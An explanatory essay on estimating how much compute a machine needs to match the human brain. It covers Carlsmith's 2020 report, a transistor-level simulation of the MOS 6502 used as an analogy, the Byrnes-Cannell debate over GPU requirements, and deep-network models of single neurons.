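# Operations the brain performs and the compute a machine needs to match it

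## What is being counted: the brain's operations and the machine's

People who try to forecast when artificial intelligence (AI) will match human abilities often start from the brain, because it is the only system known to have them. They estimate how much calculation a brain does each second, then ask when a computer will do as much at an affordable price. The usual unit is the FLOP, a floating-point operation such as adding or multiplying two numbers. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second, and "compute" means the amount of calculation a machine does or can do.

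Multiplying two four-digit numbers on paper requires sixteen single-digit products and a good deal of carrying and adding, which takes a person perhaps 100 seconds. If the brain performs 10^15 operations per second, it performs 10^17 operations in that time to get an answer that a processor gets with one operation.

Some of that gap comes from how the operations are counted. The person was also looking at the paper, steering a pencil and staying upright, so perhaps only a small part of the brain's activity went into the arithmetic. If that part was a millionth, the arithmetic took 10^11 operations. The processor's single operation also consists of many smaller ones. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith 2020) cites designs for circuits that multiply two 32-bit numbers, each with more than 20,000 transistors. Even if every transistor counts as an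 operation, the brain still used about five million times as many.

A machine does not need 10^17 operations to multiply, and nobody infers from the brain's activity that it does. People are tempted to make that inference only for tasks like writing software, where the most efficient method is unknown. The brain's figure can also be too low. For decades people could recognise objects in photographs at a glance, but no program could do it well on any computer, so the brain's figure was no guide to what a machine of the time would have needed.

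### Counting spikes at synapses

The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, cells that specialise in sending and receiving signals. Each has a long projection, the axon, whose branches end at synapses, which are junctions with other cells. An average neuron has between 1,000 and 10,000 synapses. When the voltage across a neuron's membrane crosses a threshold, a brief electrical pulse, or spike, runs down the axon. At a synapse, the spike can trigger a release of chemicals that raise or lower the next neuron's voltage, making that neuron more or less likely to spike. The size of this effect on the voltage is the synapse's weight. Weights change with experience, and neuroscientists think much of learning consists of those changes.

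The standard estimate of the brain's computing power multiplies the number of synapses by the average rate at which spikes reach each one, and by the FLOP needed to reproduce the effect of one spike arriving at a synapse. Carlsmith's calculation, rounded to powers of ten, is as follows.

| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses in the brain | 10^14 | 10^15 |
| Spikes reaching each synapse per second | 0.1 | 1 |
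| Spikes reaching synapses per second, whole brain | 10^13 | 10^15 |
| FLOP per arriving spike | 1 | 100 |
| FLOP/s for the whole brain | 10^13 | 10^17 |

All of these inputs are uncertain. Synapses are hard to count because they are visible only under an electron microscope and start to decay soon after death. Some neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, but recordings from living brains mostly show rates between 0.01 and 10, and these recordings may over-represent the more active cells. Carlsmith relies instead on an argument from the energy that spikes use. Lennie calculated in 2003 that an average of 1.8 spikes per second per neuron would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Lennie's estimate for the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, was 0.16 spikes per second per neuron.

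One spike through a synapse takes a single FLOP if all that matters is adding the synapse's weight to the next neuron's voltage. The high value of 100 allows for complications such as the rise and fall of a synapse's effect over some 20 milliseconds, which another researcher, Sarpeshkar, estimated would take 40 FLOP, and learning. Carlsmith also counts the compute for each neuron's "decision" whether to fire, and simplified models of that give the same range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. He admits that he chose the low and high values somewhat arbitrarily.

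Several earlier estimates of the brain's operations multiplied its number of synapses by a firing rate. Merkle in 1989 took 10^15 synapses at 10 impulses per second and got 10^16. Bostrom in 1998 assumed 100 signals per second and got 10^17, while Tegmark in 2017 assumed one and got 10^15. Carlsmith lists nine such estimates, which run from about 10^12 to 10^17 in various units, and observes that they differ mainly in the synapse counts and firing rates they use. Because the estimates share a method, their rough agreement is only weak evidence that the method is right.

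The choice of which event to count affects the estimate even more than the inputs do. A simulation that updates every synapse each millisecond, whether or not a spike has arrived, makes 10^17 to 10^18 updates per second, at least a thousand times the spike count. Thagard treated proteins as the processors and estimated 10^21 calculations per second.

The table starts with facts about the brain, such as its synapses and spikes. It then adds the number of FLOP per spike, which is a judgement about what a computer program would have to include. Using that number turns the calculation from a description of the brain into an estimate of the compute a machine would need.

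### Three quantities

The *brain operation count* is the number of brain events per second that someone chooses to treat as operations. If the events are spikes at synapses, the count is 10^13 to 10^15.

*Minimum compute* is the least compute any possible program would need to do a task as well as a person does, even if nobody ever writes that program. It is about one operation for the four-digit multiplication. For most of what people do, nobody knows even roughly what it is.

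*Compute needed with known methods* is the compute a task takes with the algorithms and training methods that developers have at a given date. It can never be less than the minimum. It falls as methods improve, sometimes by a lot, and it has no value for a task that nobody yet knows how to program. Developers pay for this quantity, and a forecaster who wants a date for human-level AI has to make some claim about it, but neuroscience supplies a different quantity, the brain operation count.

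Both of the machine quantities come in two kinds. Running compute is what a finished system uses while it works. Training compute is the total used to produce the system by showing it examples or letting it practise, and adjusting it after each round. Carlsmith's example is ResNet-152, an image classifier from the 2010s, which needs about 10^10 FLOP to label one picture and took about 10^19 FLOP to train, a billion times more. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program, played about five million games against itself during training. Developers train a system when they cannot write the program themselves. A multiplication circuit needs no training because people already knew the algorithm and could simply build it.

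A brain has no clean division between training and use, since it learns while it works. *More than MACs* (Olin-Ammentorp, 2025) compares brains and machines by energy. It finds that 25 years of human life, at about 100 watts for the whole body, use roughly as much energy as training a language model with 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), or about 22 megawatt-hours. Energy is a poor stand-in for compute, but the comparison shows why a figure in FLOP/s, which is the rate of computation needed to keep a system running, leaves out the total needed to train it.

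### Carlsmith's estimate

Carlsmith's report of September 2020 is the most cited attempt to estimate how much compute a machine would need to match the brain. He wrote it for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker since renamed Coefficient Giving, which wanted to know when AI systems would be able to do what people do. Carlsmith trained in philosophy, and he consulted more than 30 experts.

He asks how many FLOP/s would be enough for a computer to do any cognitive task the brain can do, given the right software. He treats a task as a relation between inputs and outputs. His examples include reading a description of a complex software problem and producing working code within an hour, and reviewing a *Nature* submission within a week. How the machine gets from input to output doesn't matter, nor does whether it is conscious.

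He tries four methods:

- The mechanistic method estimates the FLOP/s needed to model the brain's signalling in enough detail to reproduce its performance, which is where the synapse count comes in.
- The functional method takes a part of the brain whose job a computer can already approximate, such as the retina, and scales up to the whole.
- The limit method starts from the brain's energy supply and uses a physical minimum on the energy cost of erasing information to cap the FLOP/s that could be required.
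- The communication method compares how fast brains and computers move information around, and guesses that their computing power stands in a similar relation.

In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, a summary of his full report, Carlsmith (2020) puts the most weight on the mechanistic method, which gives a range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Overall, he thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to perform tasks as well as the brain. He gives less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is required.

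Both of those statements give an upper bound on the minimum, but no lower bound. The true requirement could be below the range of 10^13 to 10^17, because 10^13 is only the low end of what a fairly brain-like model might use, and nothing in the report rules out a clever program that does the job with far less. Carlsmith finds the reasons for going lower more persuasive than the reasons for going higher. Neurons are noisy, and the brain may use many of them to represent one thing reliably, while a digital computer has no such noise to average away. In one study he cites, about ten variables could describe the activity of local networks of thousands of neurons.

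He explains the logic with an analogy. Suppose some people want to build a bridge and wonder whether they have enough bricks, and they have one existing bridge to study. If it is brick, they can count its bricks. If it is steel, they can try to work out how many bricks would replace the steel. If the answer is 100,000, then 100,000 bricks are enough, but fewer might be enough too, because they have examined one design and have not worked out the limits of bridge-building. In the same way, a successful study of the brain yields a *sufficient budget*, an amount of compute that would be enough, though less might also be. Such a budget can be far above the minimum. In the multiplication example, a budget based on the brain would be 10^17 operations, although one is enough.

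Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised on the project, expected, however, that for at least some tasks the brain's methods are close to the most efficient possible, and that those tasks use most of its resources. If so, a count of the brain's activity would be direct evidence of the minimum compute those tasks require. Carlsmith did not investigate this. The idea is somewhat plausible for seeing and moving, which have evolved over a very long time, but hardly plausible for arithmetic. Nobody has shown where most other human work falls between those two.

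A computer also needs enough memory and fast enough links between its chips, as well as enough FLOP/s. Carlsmith assumes that neither is ever the bottleneck, which is a big assumption. His reference chip is the V100, a graphics processor that cost about $10,000 in 2020 and performs up to 10^14 FLOP/s. Ten of them would supply 10^15 FLOP/s, but by his own rough comparison, storing one byte for each synapse would take between 3,000 and 30,000. Hardware on this scale already existed. Japan's Fugaku supercomputer, which cost around $1 billion, ran at about 4×10^17 FLOP/s. If his best guess was right, the computers of 2020 had enough raw speed to match a person, but developers lacked the programs. Carlsmith himself said that his estimate was no reason to expect human-level systems soon.

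### What "equivalent to the brain" could mean

People often speak of "the FLOP/s equivalent to the brain". Asking for this number is like asking how many bricks are equivalent to a steel bridge. Carlsmith thinks such a question has no answer until the person asking says what they want to know. He identifies four things the phrase could mean but is not satisfied with any of them.

The compute needed to match the brain could mean the fewest FLOP/s at which any program could do the brain's tasks. This minimum compute for running is a definite quantity, but brains and present AI systems are particular designs, so they give only indirect evidence about the best possible one. Knowing the minimum would not help much in predicting when machines will match the brain, because computers could have enough FLOP/s for decades before anybody found the program.

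Or they might want the program to work somewhat like the brain. Neuroscience then bears directly on the answer, but somebody has to decide how much likeness to require. A program could divide its work between two halves, as the brain's hemispheres do, but within each half use the most efficient method possible, however unlike the brain's. If that is brain-like enough, the compute needed is again an unknown minimum. If it isn't, somebody has to draw a line between the features the program must share with the brain and those it needn't, perhaps requiring spikes and connections but not individual ion channels (the pores that let charge through a neuron's membrane). Carlsmith could find no principled place to draw it. Someone who only wants a machine to write software has no reason to require this likeness at all.

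He does attach probabilities to one admittedly arbitrary version, a model with a unit for every neuron and a connection for every synapse, each playing roughly the same role as its original. He gives a probability of about 15% that such a model would need less than 10^13 FLOP/s and about 30% that it would need between 10^13 and 10^15, with a median of around 10^15. This claim is narrower than the one about matching the brain's performance by any means, although both include the figure 10^15.

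A third meaning covers only systems that some process could actually find, such as the first ones that people will build or those that a certain kind of training would produce. This comes close to the compute needed with known methods. Carlsmith's favourite version is the FLOP/s of the first human-built systems, because it bears most directly on when AI will arrive. But estimating it requires answers to nearly every other question in the field, such as which kinds of training lead to which abilities and with how much data, and counting synapses doesn't help answer them.

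The remaining possibility is to treat the brain as a computer and ask for its specification. Carlsmith applies a useful test, which he credits to Christiano. A good definition, applied to a V100, should return the 10^14 FLOP/s that the chip actually performs. "Operations per second" does badly because an operation is whatever the analyst treats as basic. A brain opens and closes ion channels far more often than it passes spikes across synapses, so an analyst who counts the spikes has to justify that choice. Counting the additions and multiplications the brain literally performs is no better. Some of its processes may amount to an addition, but others will take several FLOP to imitate, so the analyst again has to decide what a model must include.

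He finds one version of the computer analogy more promising. It measures a machine's capacity by the minimum FLOP/s needed to cover all the useful tasks that a programmer of unlimited skill could program it to do. This gives the right answer for a V100, since no programmer can get more than 10^14 FLOP/s out of it. For a brain, the answer depends on what counts as programming. If only teaching counts, the brain's capacity is set by the most demanding task anyone could learn, which is certainly more demanding than long multiplication at one product every 100 seconds. If adjusting synapses directly also counts, then at some point the programmer stops programming the brain and starts building a different device out of it, and nobody has said where that point is.

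### Which quantity recent papers estimate

The published estimates listed in *Brain performance in FLOPS*, by the AI forecasting research group AI Impacts, range from 10^12 to 10^28. Much of the spread arises because the estimates answer different questions. Drexler compared AI systems with brains at narrow tasks and concluded that less than 10^15 FLOP/s covers the brain's basic functional capacity. Sandberg and Bostrom's figures of 10^18 to 10^25 do not contradict his, because they are for emulating a brain at increasing levels of biological detail.

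Carlsmith's figure of 10^15 FLOP/s is still in use, though its meaning tends to change from one paper to the next. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, treats it as the amount of computation equivalent to what the brain does, then adjusts it upwards to estimate the compute needed to run AI on the hardest tasks. Shiller's *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) uses it as enough compute to run one kind of system, which achieves brain-like competence by brain-like means, in order to estimate how many AI systems with person-like traits the world's chips could support. The estimated number of minds is very sensitive to this figure. In one of Shiller's illustrations, 2×10^22 FLOP/s are available for digital minds in 2050, which is enough for 20,000 minds if each needs 10^18 FLOP/s, or 20 million if each needs 10^15.

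Olin-Ammentorp, of Argonne National Laboratory, makes a new count by multiplying 10^14 to 10^15 synapses by 0.7 spikes per second, which gives 7×10^13 to 7×10^14 synaptic events per second. This figure counts only the brain's operations, and Olin-Ammentorp concedes that equating a synaptic event with a multiplication is "undoubtedly reductive". Divided by the brain's 20 watts, it comes to between 3.5 and 35 trillion operations per second per watt. Most of the 170 AI chips in a survey fall short of even the lower figure. The brain does worse in the paper's other comparison, which is energy per word of language. A person speaking at 200 words per minute uses about 6 joules of brain energy per word, and large language models on current graphics processors use less, provided that the chips handle many requests at once.

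Sharma (2026), in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, chooses 10^16 FLOP/s from a range of 10^15 to 10^17 that depends on which neural events one counts. Counting spikes crossing synapses gives the low end, and including processes inside the neuron's branches and slower chemical signals raises the figure. This figure also counts the brain's operations. Sharma uses it as a benchmark for how much machine computation a civilisation's energy could power, and says that silicon running at 10^16 FLOP/s would not reproduce a mind just by reaching that rate.

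*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) concludes that a moderately detailed emulation of a human brain would need a cluster close in capability to Colossus, the supercomputer of the AI company xAI. An emulation has to reproduce the brain's own workings, so the compute it needs does not indicate the minimum needed to perform the brain's tasks.

The estimate of 6.24×10^18 FLOP/s by Ma and Guo (2025), in *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain*, needs the most caution. They propose that neurons work in spherical clusters which store and process information as patterns of spikes, and they calculate what a whole brain built that way could do. The estimate depends on that theory being right, and the simulations behind it cover only small clusters, some with just five or ten neurons. Even if the theory is right, the estimate is of the brain's total capacity, not how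 much of it any task needs. The choice of estimate still greatly affects comparisons between brains and machines. Sharma calculates that the world's entire energy supply could power 2×10^25 FLOP/s on present hardware, the equivalent of two billion brains. Using Ma and Guo's figure would reduce that to about three million.

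## A 1975 microprocessor simulated transistor by transistor

Counting synapses and spikes gives an estimate of the compute needed to imitate the brain's parts. Nobody can compare that with the compute needed to do the brain's work as efficiently as possible, because nobody knows the most efficient method. The comparison is possible for a 1975 microprocessor. Hobbyists have mapped its wiring and simulated it transistor by transistor, and any modern computer can do the same calculations directly.

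The chip is the MOS 6502, which went into production in 1975. It had about 3,500 transistors and, according to *A 6502 Emulator*, was the cheapest microprocessor on the market at launch. Its clock ran at 1 to 3 million cycles a second (MHz), and each instruction took a few cycles. The Apple I used it, and Atari's Video Computer System used a nearly identical version.

### From photographs to a running simulation

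A transistor in the 6502 works as a switch. The voltage on one of its three terminals, the gate, determines whether current can flow between the other two. Simulating the chip therefore requires its netlist, which lists the wires each transistor joins and the wire that controls it. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) describes how a group called Visual6502 recovered the netlist from the chip itself. The group dissolved the casing of several chips in hot sulphuric acid, took 72 photographs through light microscopes, and traced the wires partly by software and partly by hand. They found 3,510 switching transistors. Another 1,018 transistors, which hold wires at a high voltage by default, did not show up in the photographs, so the group inferred them from the rest of the circuit.

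The clock signal alternates between low and high, so each cycle has two halves. Wojtowicz (2015), in *Java Based Transistor Level CPU Simulation Speedup Techniques*, sets out what a simulator does in each half:

1. It flips the clock wire and puts it on a list of wires to examine.
2. For each wire on the list, it finds the group of wires that switched-on transistors currently join to it.
3. It sets the whole group low if the group includes the ground wire. Otherwise it sets the group high if anything in it supplies a high voltage.
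4. When a changed wire is the gate of a transistor, that transistor may switch on or off. The wires at its ends then go on the list for the next pass.
5. It repeats these passes until the list is empty, which usually takes 10 to 18 of them.

The simulator also handles the chip's memory reads and writes. Wojtowicz counted 46,000 groups of wires in 80 to 90 clock cycles, or about 540 per cycle. Most groups contained only one to three wires. In the real chip, these changes happen in parallel and finish within a millionth of a second.

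This is a simplified model of a transistor. According to NESdev Wiki's *6502*, it treats every signal as high, low or floating (not connected to anything that sets it) and ignores exact voltages. The simulation is still slow. The first public version, which ran in a web browser with an animation of the chip, ran at about one cycle per second. A version in the faster language C soon reached 1,000 cycles per second. Michael Steil's *perfect6502*, a highly optimised descendant of these programs, runs at 1/30 of the speed of a 1 MHz chip on a high-end processor from 2020.

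That is about 33,000 simulated cycles per second. The processor running the simulation (the host) has a clock of 3 to 4 GHz, or 3 to 4 billion cycles per second, so it uses about 10^5 of them to simulate each 6502 cycle. This ratio understates the overhead because a modern processor does far more per cycle than a 6502 does.

The overhead also depends on the hardware running the simulation. Peter Monta converted most of the netlist to logic gates and ran it on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits users can reconfigure after manufacture. The FPGA ran at about 50 MHz and matched the speed of a real 6502, using about 50 of its own cycles for each simulated cycle. It needed so few because an FPGA can update many parts of a circuit at once, as the original chip does, while an ordinary processor updates only a few at a time.

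### The cost of one multiplication

The 6502 has no multiply instruction, so programmers had to build multiplication out of shifts and additions. A routine in NESdev Wiki's *8-bit Multiply* multiplies two 8-bit numbers by binary long multiplication. It goes through one number bit by bit, adding the other number to a running total whenever the bit is 1 and shifting the total one place for every bit. This takes between 137 and 169 cycles, depending on how many bits are 1, and about 153 on average. At 10^5 host cycles per 6502 cycle, a transistor-level simulation takes about 15 million host cycles to run an average multiplication.

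An emulator that works instruction by instruction does not simulate the transistors. It stores the contents of the chip's registers (its few internal storage cells) as ordinary variables, reads the next instruction, and makes the change it specifies. The multiplication routine executes about 54 instructions on average. If a simple emulator spends 20 cycles of the host computer on each, which is a rough guess, the multiplication takes about 1,000 cycles. A programmer who knows that the routine multiplies can also skip emulating the instructions and use the host's multiply instruction.

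| Method | Host cycles for one 8-bit multiplication |
|---|---|
| Simulate the transistors | about 15,000,000 |
| Emulate the instructions | about 1,000 |
| Multiply directly | about 3 |

All three methods give the same answer, but the most efficient uses about five million times less compute than the least efficient. Each reduction depends on knowing how the system works, since writing the emulator requires knowing what the 6502's instructions do, and replacing the routine with a multiplication requires knowing what the routine is for.

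Brain estimates count events in the brain rather than host cycles, and the chip's events can be counted too. If each evaluation of a group of wires is one operation, the 6502 performs about 540 operations per cycle, or 5×10^8 per second at 1 MHz. One multiplication then takes about 80,000 operations, although a modern processor does it with one. Adding two bytes, for which the 6502 does have an instruction, takes two or three cycles, or between 1,000 and 1,600 operations. Someone who knew only the chip's event count would overestimate the minimum compute for its arithmetic by a factor of a thousand or more, and the size of the error would depend on the task.

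### Complete data without the algorithm

Jonas and Kording used the simulated chip to test the methods of neuroscience. They had the complete wiring diagram and could record every transistor and wire, which no neuroscientist can do with a human brain. They also knew what the methods should find, since engineering students learn how a processor works. They chose three video games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's "behaviours", and analysed the recordings as if they had come from an animal.

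Researchers disabled each transistor in the simulated chip in turn and checked whether each of three games still drew its first frame. This mimics studies of patients or animals with damage to one part of the brain. Losing any of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and losing any of 1,565 made no difference. Another 186 each stopped exactly one game. Those that stopped only *Donkey Kong* belong to simple circuits, such as adders, that the game happened to need, so it would be misleading to call them "Donkey Kong transistors".

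Next they treated each switch from off to on as a spike. A few transistors spiked at rates that depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel drawn, though none directly helped set it. Averaging activity over regions of the chip produced rhythms much like those in brain recordings. A statistical test of which regions influence which others found some real connections and missed others. When the researchers reduced the activity of all 3,510 transistors to six underlying patterns, some correctly matched the clock and the signal that switches the chip between reading and writing memory, but they learned little from this about how the processor computes.

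The researchers simulated only the start of each game and did not run code of their own choosing. They think that experiments isolating a single operation would have revealed more, and that they could have searched for adders if they had known that processors contain them. But they could already simulate the chip accurately using its wiring diagram and the rule for a single transistor. Similarly, with a complete map of a brain and accurate rules for its cells, neuroscientists might be able to reproduce the brain by simulating all its parts, without knowing what a program that needs less compute would look like.

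AprVisual, a 2026 hobby project, tried to automate the search for a program that needs less compute. It simulates nearly 27,000 transistors of the Nintendo Entertainment System, a games console that used a modified 6502, and takes about 10 seconds to compute one frame, roughly 600 times too slow for play. The developers wrote software that converted the netlist into logic gates. The conversion worked, but it produced a huge program that sometimes ran slower than the direct simulation. They concluded that going further, from gates to components such as adders, would need human help. People who understood the console wrote full-speed emulators for it long ago.

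### How much behaviour to preserve

The compute an emulator needs also depends on how closely it has to match the original. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, uses the Super Nintendo as an example in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (Byrnes 2023, updated December 2025). The console, released in 1990, ran at about 3 MHz. In the 1990s, PCs running at 25 MHz could play its games with rough emulators. These often needed patches for particular games and did not always match the console pixel for pixel, but the games were recognisably the same. In 2011, a programmer who wanted a perfectly faithful emulator struggled to make it run in real time on a 3 GHz PC, which had a clock 120 times as fast as the 25 MHz machines.

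Most players had no use for the extra accuracy. The developers of mGBA, an emulator for another Nintendo console, recall that much of the community long considered the fast and "wildly inaccurate" emulator ZSNES good enough (mGBA, 2017). The accurate emulator, higan, was notoriously slow, partly because it reproduced the timing of every clock cycle. Accuracy mattered to people who compete to finish games as fast as possible, because any difference from the real console is a problem for them.

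Carlsmith's definition of matching the brain is closer to what an ordinary player wants. A machine that writes working code within an hour passes his test even if it doesn't make a particular programmer's typing errors or have the same ideas at the same moments. An emulation meant to preserve one person's memories and character would have to match much more of the original brain.

Programmers learn which details of a console they can drop by running its games and seeing what breaks, a step the example leaves out. Wojtowicz notes that instruction-level emulators often need special handling for older software that relied on undocumented features or exact timing. Nobody can do the equivalent test for the brain, because nobody has a simplified brain to run it on.

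### From the pocket calculator to the gaming PC

In his essay, Byrnes applies this reasoning to the compute needed to run artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means a system that could do science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann. He gives a 75% chance that, about three years after the method of building such a system becomes widely known, one high-end gaming PC from January 2023 could run it at human speed. The PC has an RTX 4090, a graphics processor (GPU) that performs up to 8.3×10^13 FLOP/s.

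He starts from Carlsmith's count of spikes at synapses but uses lower inputs. He thinks 10^14 synapses is a better guess than 10^15, and 0.1 spikes per second a better guess than 1, which gives 10^13 to 10^14 spikes reaching synapses each second. He allows one FLOP for each spike, where Carlsmith allowed up to 100. He supports this with a model of cortical neurons in which clusters of synapses do little more than check whether several signals have arrived together, which could take much less than one FLOP per spike. The upper end of his range is therefore 10^14 FLOP/s, about what the GPU supplies.

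Byrnes argues for a lower estimate by analogy with a pocket calculator. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly in a few cycles. It can also multiply them by simulating a calculator's chip, tracking thousands of transistors and wires, but this takes much more compute. By analogy, someone who understood the brain's learning algorithms and wrote them sensibly for silicon would need much less compute than someone who simulated neurons running those algorithms. Byrnes suggests that the difference might be a factor of 100, though he says he has no justification for the number.

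His estimate of 10^14 FLOP/s does not include this factor, so the saving is a safety margin that he would need only if his other guesses were too low. At Carlsmith's 100 FLOP per spike, for example, 10^14 spikes per second would take 10^16 FLOP/s, and only the full factor of 100 would bring the requirement back down to one GPU.

The 6502 shows that this kind of reduction in compute can be large, but not how large it would be for the brain. The factor of 10^5 in host cycles doesn't apply to Byrnes's estimate, because it includes the work of finding and updating groups of wires, while he already counts only one FLOP per spike. Counting the chip's events gave a factor of between 1,000 and 80,000 for arithmetic, which is more than he assumes. However, much of the 6502's activity goes into fetching and decoding instructions, and the brain may have no equivalent overhead to remove.

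Byrnes calls 10^14 FLOP/s a very conservative upper bound. It is better described as a proposed sufficient budget, since it assumes that one FLOP per spike is enough and that somebody finds the right algorithms. It is not an estimate of the compute needed with the methods known in 2023. When he wrote, the median forecast on the prediction site Metaculus was 3×10^17 FLOP/s for an AI at human parity, five years after its first demonstration, which is about 3,000 times his figure. He wondered whether the forecasters were assuming no important new algorithms, and thought that a brute-force system might pass Metaculus's easier test while using far more compute than a better design. His main worry was similarly that researchers might miss some principle that saves the brain many orders of magnitude of compute, and make up for it with larger machines.

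### Cannell's objections

Jacob Cannell, who has written at length about AI hardware and the brain's efficiency, accepted 10^14 spikes at synapses per second as a reasonable estimate but objected to equating them with 10^14 of a GPU's FLOP. A GPU reaches its top speed only when it multiplies large tables of numbers in which nearly every entry matters. Each neuron in the cortex connects to only a few of the neurons it could reach. Cannell calculated that a table with room for the missing connections would have 10^15 entries, mostly zeros. Updating it 100 times a second would take 10^17 FLOP/s, a thousand times Byrnes's figure.

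AprVisual's GPU program had this problem on a small scale. It ran 10 to 18 times slower than AprVisual's ordinary program because it recalculated every wire in each half-cycle, although only a few hundred had changed.

Cannell's next objection is about memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can fetch stored numbers. A GPU that serves many users at once can fetch a weight and use it for all of them, but one running a single mind would use each weight only once before fetching the next. That requires about one byte per FLOP, or 10^14 bytes per second for a brain-sized model. An RTX 4090 can fetch 10^12 bytes per second, so Cannell concludes that the model would need 100 of them.

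Byrnes had argued that the brain's knowledge takes up much less space than one would expect from its number of synapses. He put it at no more than about 10 gigabytes, or a thousandth of a bit per synapse. An RTX 4090 could read that much data 100 times a second. In 2024 he raised the limit to 100 gigabytes, after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books. A system at that limit would not fit in the card's 24 gigabytes of memory. Byrnes kept his 75% figure because, he said, he had already allowed for errors of this size. He also expects only a small part of what a person knows to be in use at any one time.

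Cannell replied that the amount of information is irrelevant, because compact storage takes more compute to use. In his example, a small neural network can store a three-dimensional scene compactly, but it has to use all its parameters to compute a single point. A larger structure, such as a tree or a lookup table, finds the point in a few steps. Multiplication on the 6502 is a modest example of the same tradeoff. *Keldon's 119 cycle multiply with 16-bit output* gives a routine that uses 512 bytes of tables and mentions another that uses about two kilobytes and takes 38 cycles, a quarter of the usual time. Cannell thinks the brain uses the large, sparse form of a circuit, while language models do similar work with a compact form that takes more compute to run.

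If that were so, Byrnes answered, the brain should get more thinking out of each FLOP than a language model does. He estimated that running GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, once forwards and once backwards, as in a training step, takes 3×10^11 FLOP. If the brain runs at 10^14 FLOP/s and a tenth of the cortex does comparable work, that tenth uses 3×10^12 FLOP in the 0.3 seconds he allows for a thought, ten times as much as GPT-3. Cannell put GPT-3's figure nearer 8×10^11 FLOP and the brain's between 3×10^11 and 3×10^12, which makes them about equal. He added that the brain manages this with far less training data. Neither could measure whether a pass through GPT-3 achieves as much as 0.3 seconds of human thought, so the comparison gives little support to either side.

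Byrnes made a stronger argument to another reader, a computer engineer who proposed one multiplication and one addition per synapse, a thousand times a second. He replied that a program need not have a unit for every neuron. The brain may represent a concept by a set of active neurons scattered across a large pool, but a program could give each concept a serial number. Cannell's large, mostly empty table would then be unnecessary too. This weakens Cannell's figure of 10^17 FLOP/s, which is the compute a neuron-by-neuron model would need on a GPU. It weakens his point about compact storage less, because nobody has written the program and its memory traffic is unknown. Byrnes lowered his probabilities a little after reading Cannell's comments on a draft. Even if Cannell is right that the job takes 100 gaming GPUs, that is little hardware for an AI company, though far too much for a home PC.

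### Whether a brain has layers to skip

The 6502 is easy to simulate without modeling every transistor because engineers built it in layers. Transistors make up logic gates, gates make up adders, and adders and registers carry out instructions. An engineer can replace an adder with a different circuit or a line of code that gives the same sums, and programs will run as before. The designers also published a list of the chip's instructions, so the writer of an emulator knows what behavior to reproduce.

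Even for this chip, a model with only high and low signals misses some behavior. When a programmer ran a standard test suite on Monta's FPGA version, it passed on every official instruction and failed on 16 unofficial ones. The designers never intended programs to use those 16, and their results depend on the actual voltages in the real chip.

Evolution keeps changes that help an animal survive and reproduce, even if they make a circuit depend on an accidental chemical property of the layer below, because it has no official instruction set to preserve. Jonas and Kording point out that the brain has hundreds of types of neuron, while the chip has one type of transistor, and that specialists disagree about how to divide the brain into areas. Within a single area, cells often respond in very different ways. Together, these points suggest that a part of the brain may be harder to replace with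 a simple equivalent than an adder is.

There are still reasons to expect some layers. Neurons are noisy and sometimes die, so a brain that relied on the exact state of every part would keep failing. The cortex also has much repeated structure. Byrnes describes it as bundles of about 100 neurons, called minicolumns, with about 100 minicolumns to a column. He guesses that a future programmer might write a minicolumn's function directly instead of simulating its 100 neurons, though nobody yet knows what that function is. He also regards the cerebellum, which contains most of the brain's neurons, as largely a workaround for slow nerve signals, a problem that silicon doesn't have.

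A wiring diagram may not show whether a circuit is organized in layers. In AprVisual's netlist, about 94.5% of the circuit forms a single tangle in which every part can affect every other, so the developers found no useful order for working through it from inputs to outputs, even though engineers had designed the circuit in layers. The brain could also have layers even if a map of it shows a similar tangle. A programmer who found them might reduce the compute needed by a factor of 100 or much more, but if there are none, the saving could be close to nothing.

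## Modelling one neuron, a small circuit and a whole brain

Nobody knows whether the brain as a whole has layers of detail that a program could skip, but researchers can test how much detail they can leave out for a single neuron. They take a detailed simulation of one cell, record its input and output spikes, and train an artificial neural network to produce the same outputs from the same inputs. If the network does this with fewer operations, it can replace the simulation.

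### A deep network in place of one neuron

*Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks* (Beniaguev, Segev and London, 2020) uses a detailed simulation of a pyramidal cell from layer 5 of a rat's cortex, a large and elaborate kind of neuron. The cell receives most of its inputs on dendrites, the branches that lead to its cell body. The simulation divides the dendrites into small compartments with 12 kinds of ion channel and solves thousands of equations to track the voltages. The researchers fed the simulated cell random spikes through 1,278 synaptic inputs and recorded its voltage and output spikes every millisecond.

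They first tried the method on an integrate-and-fire neuron, a textbook model that adds up its inputs, lets the total decay, and fires when the total passes a threshold. A network with a single hidden unit reproduced it almost perfectly. The pyramidal cell was much harder to reproduce. Fully connected networks of many sizes failed, but a temporal convolutional network with seven layers of 128 filters each succeeded. This kind of network slides learned filters over the recent input.

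The network's accuracy score was 0.9911, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect prediction. The score is the chance that the network gives a higher spike probability to a random millisecond with a spike than to a random millisecond without one. The network also accounted for 94.6% of the variation in the cell's voltage.

Most of the difficulty came from NMDA receptors. Their current lasts for tens of milliseconds and depends on the local voltage, which is affected by activity at neighbouring synapses. When the researchers removed these receptors from the simulation, a network with one hidden layer of 128 units did just as well.

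Carlsmith worked out how much compute the seven-layer network needs. For each millisecond, the first layer applies 128 filters to 1,278 inputs over 35 time steps, which takes 5.7 million multiplications and as many additions. The other six layers take another 3.4 million of each. He rounds the total up to 10 million of each, or 2×10^7 FLOP per millisecond, which is 2×10^10 FLOP/s for one neuron. For 10^11 neurons, that is 2×10^21 FLOP/s, two million times the 10^15 FLOP/s that he thinks is probably enough for the whole brain.

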